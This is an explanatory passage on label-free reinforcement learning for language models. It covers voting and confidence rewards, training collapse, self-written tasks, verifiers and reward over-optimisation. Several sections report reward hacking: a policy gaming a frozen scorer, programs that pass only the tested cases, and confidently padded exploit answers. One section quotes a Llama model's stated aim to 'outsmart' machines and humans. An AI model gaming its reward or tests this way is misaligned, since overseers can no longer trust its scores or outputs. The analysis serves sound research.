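Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards and still make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose ten solutions contain two copies of one wrong answer, one correct answer, and seven other wrong answers that all differ. The vote picks the repeated answer, and seven of the ten rewards are correct. In GRPO, the two copies get an advantage of 2 and the other eight solutions get −0.5. The update therefore makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and penalises the correct answer as much as each of the seven other wrong ones.

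### Measuring confidence

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most writing tasks. A confidence reward works on any text. In Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, GRPO stays as it is and a score called self-certainty replaces the correctness reward. Write π_t(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at step t, V for the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and U for the uniform distribution, which makes every token equally likely:

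$$r_{\mathrm{SC}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v} \log\big(V\,\pi_t(v)\big)$$

The score is zero if the model has no idea which token comes next, and it grows as the distribution moves away from uniform. Other researchers reward low entropy instead. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi_t) = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v)$$

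The two scores often agree, but not always. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens:

| Probabilities of the next token | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.46 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the model splits nearly all the probability between two tokens and gives almost none to the others. This is the most confident of the four cases by self-certainty, whereas the row above is the most confident by entropy. Self-certainty therefore depends more on how strongly the model rules out tokens than on how strongly it favours a single one.

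A third option is to use the probability of the text that the model actually wrote, either as a product over its tokens or as the average of their logarithms:

$$r_{\mathrm{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_t(y_t), \qquad r_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_t(y_t)$$

Both have an obvious loophole:

| Answer | Product | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, each with probability 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
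| 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8 | 0.000014 | −0.22 |
| The same 50, then 50 repetitive tokens at 0.99 | 0.000009 | −0.12 |

Scoring an answer by the product of its token probabilities favours short answers, whatever their content. Using the average instead removes that bias but lets the model raise its score by adding predictable text, and the easiest text to predict is a repetition of what came before.

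These loopholes show up quickly in training. When Zhao and colleagues used the logarithm of the product as the reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers became shorter and less accurate. Rewarding the average log-probability made a smaller Qwen model's answers too long, and an entropy reward made that smaller model repeat a single character whatever the prompt. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found similar failures in a newer Qwen model. Rewarding the product made its answers too brief, and rewarding either low entropy or the average log-probability made it repeat itself. Rewards based on self-certainty and majority votes also did damage, but more slowly.

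### The Intuitor experiments

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems of MATH, with a different reward in each run:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
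| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, rewarding agreement with the vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and self-certainty came close. Training the same model on random rewards severely damaged it, so arbitrary rewards don't explain these gains. Self-certainty also worked on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 30.2% to 37.2%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 37.4%.

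The improvement on code is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to self-certainty encouraging the model to reason in words before writing a program. In one of their examples, the model trained on correct answers returned only the empty template from the prompt, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model followed instructions. The result also depended on the KL penalty. With beta at 0.005, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 15.3%, but with no penalty it was 8.1%, below the untrained model's accuracy.

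The 1.5-billion-parameter version clearly gained more from learning the format than from learning mathematics. It began with 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training on self-certainty raised its score to 71.1% in 58 updates, which is too few to learn that much arithmetic. A Llama base model that also scored near zero didn't improve, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it started with too little knowledge of the chat format to build on.

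Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current policy. When the team used a frozen copy of the starting model instead, after about 100 updates the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen model gave that text very high self-certainty scores, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. The version with the current policy stayed stable in the same test. But the main runs with the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models lasted only 58 updates, about one pass through the problems, so they provide little evidence about longer training.

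### Sharpening

Votes and confidence scores both tend to make a model's likely answers more likely. For the vote, this follows directly from the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. The majority answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so if p is the majority's share of the probability, a perfectly trained round changes it to p′, where

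$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the most common answer has a share of 0.40 and is wrong, while the correct answer has 0.35. If each round starts from the policy that the last one produced, then at beta 1 the shares are:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
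| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the majority answer had been correct, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. The reward rises identically in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the reward whether the majority answer is correct.

Log-probability rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the log of the starting policy's probability for the whole answer, the optimum is

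$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

At beta 1 this squares every probability and rescales. Answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 end up at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening and explain why it can be useful even though it adds no new information. A model can rate one answer above every other and still rarely produce it, because the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of alternatives. Finding that answer by sampling then takes many attempts for every question. Training does this computation in advance, and requires more of it when the answer was less probable under the original model.

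Theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding, published in January 2026, also assume that the reward is the model's log-probability. They don't cover self-rewarding as Yuan and colleagues used the term, where the model scores answers with a judging prompt.

Sharpening whole texts can favour a different answer from sharpening final answers. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer through one stock solution with probability 0.10, and the right answer through 20 different solutions with probability 0.02 each. The right answer has a total probability of 0.40 and wins the vote, but a log-probability reward favours the stock solution. This is a reason to prefer voting when final answers can be compared, at least for problems that can be solved in many ways.

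### What the convergence theorem proves

He and colleagues prove that when the vote is repeated indefinitely, the majority answer's share of the probability converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of exp(−1/β) at each iteration. This holds if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. Solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the probability of all other solutions goes to 0.

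The stated rate holds only if every update reaches the optimum for the current votes. Real training takes one small step and then votes again. If each step covers a fraction η of the distance to that optimum, the proof in the appendix gives a slower factor, which applies once the share is close to 1:

$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

When beta is 1, each full step shrinks the gap to 37% of its previous size, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance shrinks it to 94%. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its original size therefore takes about 35 of the smaller steps, compared with two or three full steps.

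The second assumption is also too weak as the main text states it. A share that rises from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each gain half the last, keeps increasing but never passes 0.60. The appendix fixes this by requiring η to stay above a fixed positive value. It also makes the current policy the reference model at every iteration. With a fixed reference model and a stable majority, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64.

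To check the assumptions, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions in each vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 updates. The main experiments drew only eight solutions per vote, which makes the outcome much less stable. In the example above, if the other answers are scattered, the correct answer would win outright in about 36% of eight-solution votes despite its smaller share.

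More importantly, the theorem doesn't predict collapse, in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. If training sharpened each problem separately and the majorities stayed fixed, the model would end up as accurate as its initial vote. A model whose initial vote was right on 40% of problems would finish at 40% accuracy, which is normally better than the accuracy of its single answers at the start. TTRL rose above the accuracy of its initial vote, and some of He and colleagues' runs fell almost to zero. In both cases, training on one problem must have changed the answers to others, an effect the theorem leaves out.

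One of their own experiments shows the gap. They collected votes on 1,024 problems once and made 1,024 updates with those fixed votes. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three maths tests dropped to zero.

The theorem also covers only majority votes. For several other intrinsic rewards, the paper sketches a proof that assumes a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. That isn't true of self-certainty, as the paper acknowledges. Its claim that all intrinsic methods sharpen the initial distribution therefore rests partly on experiments.

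### Rise and collapse

In those experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on two years of AIME and on AMC. At first, training on votes matched, and sometimes beat, training on the correct answers. Later the vote reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the test scores fell.

The team then varied four settings to see whether better engineering would prevent this:

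| Setting | Effect with majority votes |
|---|---|
| Solutions per vote | 32 led to collapse within 180 updates and 16 within 220, while 8 or fewer lasted a full pass through the data |
| Problems per gradient step | Splitting each batch of 64 into single problems led to collapse within 20 updates |
| KL penalty | Beta of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 updates |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 worked best; lower values made the votes unstable and 1.2 lowered the peak |

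Drawing more solutions makes a vote more reliable, but He and colleagues suggest that it also strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer and so speeds up convergence, which may explain the first row. The KL penalty had a weak effect because, at beta 0.005, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰. With the most stable combination of settings, collapse came after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

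*No Free Lunch* (2025), an earlier study of confidence rewards, linked the early gains to learning the right output format, and the later decline to the loss of transitional words that support reasoning where the next token is uncertain. He and colleagues object that entropy alone can't predict which models will collapse, because their base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible if much of a base model's initial entropy is noise rather than useful uncertainty.

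Another experiment trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH-500 for 100 passes, this time rewarding average log-probability. On 22 of the problems, the model became more confident, but its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. On two, the answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

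Training on one problem could still change the answer to another. The team took six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. Each time, two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. But those two had already done so when the model trained on them directly, so they were a favourable test. A random sample of problems would show how often such training helps or harms.

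### Small datasets

Over 600 updates with majority-vote rewards, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems gave the same results across three random seeds. Training on the 40 AMC problems also caused no collapse and improved AIME scores, which fits TTRL's success on small test sets.

He et al. propose that a model trained on few problems memorises individual answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the policy trained on 32 problems had diverged from the starting model by a KL divergence of only 0.057, about half that of the policy trained on 512 problems.

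A simpler contributing factor may be that GRPO makes no update when all the solutions to a problem earn the same reward. When a model sees the same 32 problems hundreds of times, its solutions to each problem soon all reach the same answer, and the updates stop. A larger dataset keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still reach different answers.

Small datasets seem safe even when the votes are wrong. One run used 32 problems on which more than 40% of the untrained model's solutions shared the same wrong answer. After 100 updates, none of the votes were correct, but scores on AIME and AMC had improved. Correct pseudo-labels can't explain this improvement. A likelier explanation is that the model learned to finish and format its answers, and a control run with random rewards on the same problems would help to test this.

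### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable and say that it doesn't depend on engineering choices, but their results include exceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout a full pass through DAPO-17k. For a Qwen base model of the same size, that share fell to nearly zero by update 200. Self-certainty with a KL penalty didn't collapse either, but it brought little improvement.

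Those runs might have collapsed later, since a single pass can't rule that out. The evidence suggests that collapse is common when a base model trains on a large set of problems, and that its timing depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a fine-tuned version of it improved before collapsing. Greater size didn't delay collapse in Qwen3, where the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

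The team proposes using this variation to predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the update at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards are still correct. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME, and the collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a measure based on pass@k. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed between updates 14 and 22 and the other four between 112 and 195. Measuring all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

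The paper tests only seven models, which fall into two well-separated groups, so the ranking within each group counts for less. The paper also describes the measurement as needing no correct answers, but by definition it counts how many rewards are correct, which requires comparing them with rewards from an answer key. A developer without labels would need some other sign of collapse. A rising vote reward can't provide it, because vote reward also rises in successful training.

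### Repairs to the vote

Most repairs try to stop a slight majority from taking everything. EMPO, a method from 2025, groups answers by meaning and rewards each one with its share of the samples, where an ordinary vote would give 1 or 0. Take the earlier example again, with the remaining 0.25 spread over 25 rare answers. After three perfectly trained rounds at beta 1, the shares are:

| | Start | Majority vote | Reward equal to the answer's share |
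|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Rare answers | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The correct answer even gains a little probability at first, because the rare answers lose more. But the wrong answer always has the higher reward, so further rounds would eventually remove the correct one. The repair delays this, and learning from other problems might change the vote in the meantime.

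Co-Reward, also from 2025, takes a second vote on a rephrased version of the question and adds a reward for answers that match the result. This should catch errors that depend on the wording, but it will still reward a misunderstanding that leads to the same majority answer on both versions.

Proposals from 2026 include rewards based on the whole distribution of answers, estimates of how reliable each vote is, and ways to detect when correct answers are disappearing. Detection has to happen early, because once the correct answer's share has fallen to 0.04, a sample of eight solutions contains no correct one 72% of the time. Reliability is also hard to estimate from agreement alone. The 32 problems with wrong majorities all had a winning share above 40%, so a filter that selected for large majorities would have kept them.

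Another option is to use an intrinsic reward only at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through MATH with self-certainty as the reward, then for a second pass with rewards for correct answers. The model scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with rewards for correct answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards throughout a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly worse than using correct answers alone. The order seems to matter, though these results come from one small model. The reason may be that self-certainty mainly teaches a model to write coherent solutions, and rewarding correct answers then teaches it to favour the right ones.

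## Rewards from tests the model cannot talk its way past

A majority vote fails when the model's samples share a mistake, and a model judge can give an answer a higher score because it is worded confidently. A program that tests the answer avoids both problems, and it doesn't need a stored solution as long as answers are easier to check than to find.

In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and in the version researchers use for training, each number must appear exactly once. If the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 25 and the target is 77, there are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent. One solution is 3 × 25 + 8 − 6. To check it, a program confirms that each number appears once and then computes 75, 83 and 77. With six numbers there are about 31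 million expressions, but the check needs only two more operations.

Factual questions are different. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't tell whether "Bamako" is right without looking it up.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much a model could gain by checking its own answers. A checker gives each answer a score s, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With J for average accuracy, the generation–verification gap is

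$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi), \qquad \pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(s(x,y)\big)$$

If w is exp(s/β), then π_w is the KL-penalised optimum, so the gap is what perfect training on the checker's scores would add.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the answers that pass are right, which is a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. The gap would be zero if the checker passed right and wrong answers at the same rate.

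Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had the same model check each answer once. In some runs the score was the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In others the model reasoned first and then gave a verdict or a score out of ten, or it compared answers in a knockout tournament. For three Qwen 2 models, accuracy and the gap in percentage points were:

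| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

The trivia result is expected, because a model that lacks a fact can neither state it nor check it. The Sudoku result is more surprising. Only the largest models could check a finished grid reliably enough to gain anything, even though the puzzles were only four squares by four and the rules make checking easy. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the task. On GSM8K and MATH, too, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every checking method.

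Measuring the gap before training also leaves out gains from learning the answer format. When Song and colleagues trained models on their self-checked GSM8K answers, two of the models improved by more than the gap because they had learned to put the answer where the grading program looked for it. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

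When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers. A fixed model judge therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. He et al. point out that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable however sophisticated the answers become.

### Running the code

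A model that writes its own practice problems needs correct answers to them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got the answers by running programs. The same model acted as the proposer, which wrote short Python programs and inputs for them, and the solver, which answered questions about them. The team supplied no training problems, only one starting example, a function that returns its input.

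There were three types of question. Take a program that computes x² − 3x, for which an input of 5 gives 10:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 5 | The output | Compares the answer with 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input | Runs the program on the answer |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a description | A program | Runs the answer on those inputs and on hidden ones |

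For the abduction question, −2 is as good an answer as 5, and the check accepts both.

The solver earned 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. The proposer's reward depended on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

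This rule gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver hardly ever gets right, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times. The rule does exclude impossible tasks and those that the solver always gets right, neither of which would teach the solver anything.

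The table shows average scores on three coding tests and six maths tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero is another team's model, trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated maths problems.

| Starting model and training | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 0 | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
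| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, none | 0 | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The score of 50.4 was the highest overall among the 7-billion-parameter models that the team compared, and the paper presents it as beating training on human data. That lead depends on starting from the coding model. When training started from the ordinary Qwen model, the method scored lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, but came within two points of it. That is still impressive for a method that used no curated problems, especially as its self-written tasks contained no ordinary maths questions.

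The experiment has no random-reward control, so it isn't clear how much of the Qwen models' gains came from the checked answers. Llama 3.1 8B's small gain is better evidence that the checked answers helped, because random rewards do less for Llama models. Its score rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 after reinforcement learning on curated problems.

Most of the benefit seems to come from solving the tasks. When the team trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the ordinary Qwen model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier tasks that the proposer saw as examples lowered the score more, to 43.8, probably because the new tasks became less varied.

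### Self-set problems without a test

Running a program can't settle a question about history, or even most maths questions written in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a model that sets its own problems, but labels them by majority vote among the solver's answers. The proposer earns most when about half of those answers agree with the vote. The simplest reward with this shape is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is now the share of answers that agree with the majority. It gives 1 when half the answers agree, and 0.25 when one in eight or seven in eight do.

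In Absolute Zero, p is the share of answers that are correct, whereas in R-Zero it is the share that match the most common answer. R-Zero therefore rewards a question on which half the answers share the same mistake as much as one on which half are right. The proposer can also earn the full reward with an ambiguous question, such as how many days February has, if half the answers are 28 and half are 29.

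Label accuracy is also likely to fall over successive rounds. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep agreement near one half, and a vote is least reliable on questions that are hard for the model. Running a program avoids this problem because it gives the right output however hard it is to predict.

Huang, Yu and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score on general reasoning tests by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and by 3.65 for OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family. These gains are modest, and such a short run doesn't show whether the loop would keep working over a longer one.

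Some human-made data can keep the labels from getting worse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) combines labelled problems with pseudo-labelled ones. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels rose steadily over three rounds, even as the method selected harder problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) changes R-Zero by giving the proposer a few human-written examples and training the solver on problems of medium difficulty from both human and model-written pools.

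### Checking proofs

Many theorems have no final answer to check, and a single wrong step invalidates a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The developers trained a language model as a verifier to find faults in proofs, then added meta-verification, which tests whether the faults it reports are real. Without this test, the verifier could reach the right verdict on a bad proof by reporting a nonexistent fault and missing the real one.

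The model that writes the proofs also learns to look for faults in its own work and fix them before it submits. This helps only if its self-assessment is truthful, so the reward has to make honesty pay. Suppose, with invented weights, that three quarters of the reward is the verifier's score for the proof and one quarter depends on how closely the model's own score matches it. The verifier gives a proof with a gap in it 0.5:

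| What the model does | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the proof is perfect | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Admits the gap | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Repairs the gap and claims a perfect proof | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

As the model's proofs got harder to check, the developers spent more computation on verification to label them automatically, so people didn't need to annotate them. They then used the labels to improve the verifier. But a language model still identifies the faults, so a proof containing a mistake that the verifier consistently misses will be rewarded, and the error may end up in the labels for the verifier's next round of training.

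A formal proof checker such as Lean removes that risk. The proof has to be written in a programming language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. A theorem may take a mathematician years to prove, but Lean checks the finished proof in seconds, as He and colleagues note. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language.

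Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If a faulty translation begins "for every natural number n below 0", the model can prove almost anything that follows, because there are no such numbers. Lean would be right to accept the proof, and the model would get a reward for proving nothing of interest. Checking proofs in ordinary language avoids the translation, but the verifier can then be wrong about the proof.

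### Asking a second model

For most writing, neither a proof checker nor a test suite exists. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, instead reward text that a second model finds unsurprising. With π_φ for the second model, which stays frozen, each token earns

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Cross-model entropy is the negative of this number. The second model only computes the probability of each token in the policy's answer, without generating text or following a judging prompt.

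If the reward were the sum over the whole answer, the KL-penalised optimum would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\pi_\phi(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a second model gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, then using the second model's log-probability as the reward with beta at 1 moves the policy to 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. If the policy's own log-probability had been the reward, the first answer would have risen to 0.78. The second model can therefore change the policy's most probable answer, which helps when the second model is right.

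Gorbett and Shirazi write that their reward "cannot be gamed through self-consistency", and the policy does gain nothing from agreeing with itself. But it can still gain reward by producing text that the second model overrates, such as repetition or the kind of padding that the frozen scorer overrated in the Intuitor experiments. Two models trained on much the same web pages will also share some factual errors. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could drift towards the second model's style. They saw no sign of this, but they did no long training runs.

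The tests used models of about one billion parameters or fewer, with a larger Gemma model as the verifier in the main runs. On general requests, two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the trained model to its starting point between 52.5% and 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half. On an OLMo model, the method had a win rate of only 44.0% in a direct comparison with DPO, but the two trained models scored almost the same against a common reference, at 36.2% and 37.6%, and the paper describes the method as matching DPO.

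The most useful experiment varied the verifier while the policy stayed the same, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters:

| Verifier | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| A model with random weights | 55.8% |
| The starting model itself | 63.0% |
| The largest model from another family | 70.0% |

Even random weights gave some improvement, and the model's own probabilities gave more. The verifier that added the last seven points was both independent and much more capable, so we can't credit the whole gain to independence. A larger Qwen verifier did no better than the small one, which suggests that using a verifier from another family does help.

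### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues studied whether a model could check its own work when checking is easy. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to check which numbers the expression used, whether it was valid arithmetic and whether it equalled the target. The model had to end its check with "True" or "False".

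The paper is unclear about whether the reward came from a program or from the model itself. One sentence refers to a program that computes whether the expression is correct, but elsewhere the paper describes the reward used in training as the model's own verdict. Only the second account fits the reported results. The team measured the share of rewards that matched the program's result, which they called reward accuracy, and it was well short of 100%. If the program had supplied the rewards, it would have been exactly 100%.

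Self-checking led to much better test accuracy than what He and colleagues call an entropy reward, which is the average log-probability of the answer. Reward accuracy dipped near update 200, then recovered and stayed above one half. They interpret the dip as the policy trying to exploit its own checker, and the recovery as a sign that it was learning to solve the puzzles.

The recovery alone is weak evidence for that. A checker that approved everything would have a reward accuracy equal to the policy's true accuracy, so the figure would rise whenever the policy improved. The continued rise in true accuracy throughout training is stronger evidence, because votes and confidence scores had often led to collapse. But the log-probability reward was a weak baseline, since it had already driven the same 1.7-billion-parameter model into repetition on maths problems, and a majority vote would have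 been a harder test.

He and colleagues class self-checking as an external reward, along with compilers and Lean. The rules of Countdown come from outside the model, but the model applies them and can do so badly. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts the team tried. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, rising from just over 60% to more than 80%. This fits the Sudoku result, where easy rules didn't help models that couldn't follow them.

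A few lines of code could check Countdown answers perfectly, so the experiment matters for tasks that have clear rules but no program to apply them. The model's verdicts will probably be less accurate on those tasks than they were on Countdown.

### Which tasks have tests, and what the tests miss

Tests exist where somebody can state exactly what counts as success, as in programming, formal proofs, puzzles and some calculations and simulations. In symbolic integration, for example, a program can differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the original function at several points.

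He and colleagues add ordinary text to the list. A model can reason about what comes next in a document and earn a reward if it predicts the next token correctly. The supply of text is almost unlimited, and it comes from outside the model. However, the model is rewarded for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. Advice, essays and most research judgements still have no test.

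Tests usually cover only part of what people want. Suppose the integration program compares functions only at points between 1 and 10. Asked for the integral of |x|, a model can answer x²/2 and pass, although this is wrong for every negative number. Absolute Zero has a similar weakness. Its programs are supposed to give the same output every time, and it checks this by running each one twice in Python. A program that returns the result of a coin toss passes half the time. When it passes, the task has no right answer, but the solver still guesses the expected output on about half its attempts, and the proposer earns about 0.5.

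More tests catch more accidental errors. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests 60% of the time, but passes a hundred less than 1% of the time. But training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever passes. If a model writes a correct program on 2% of its attempts and one that handles only the tested cases on 4%, two thirds of the rewarded programs are wrong. GRPO gives both kinds of program the same advantage. Models in real use have learned to exploit tests in this way.

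Testing only the output also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In the Absolute Zero run with Llama, the model occasionally produced alarming text while working on its tasks, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so this text did not lower it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues took the text as a sign that such systems still need human oversight.

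## When the reward is pushed too far

If a test accepts some wrong answers, training on it makes those answers more common. Reward models, judges and votes have the same weakness, and researchers call the result over-optimisation. A score that reflects quality among ordinary answers stops reflecting it among answers selected for high scores, so beyond some point the reward rises while quality falls.

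### A small case

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model badly misjudges one of them:

| Kind of answer | Starting probability | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The exploit might be a wrong answer padded with confident assurances. A developer who reads 100 answers from the starting model has a 90% chance of seeing none of these, and would conclude that the reward model is accurate. At the KL-penalised optimum, lowering beta has these effects:

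| | Start | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Share of exploits | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 2.75 |
| Average true quality | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 5.80 |

True quality peaks at about 0.69, when beta is near 0.6. Beyond that point the score climbs faster than before, so a developer who sees only the score would think training was going better than ever.

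### The curve for reward models

Measuring this curve with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the raters. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. Some runs used PPO with no KL penalty, and others used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

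With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score follows

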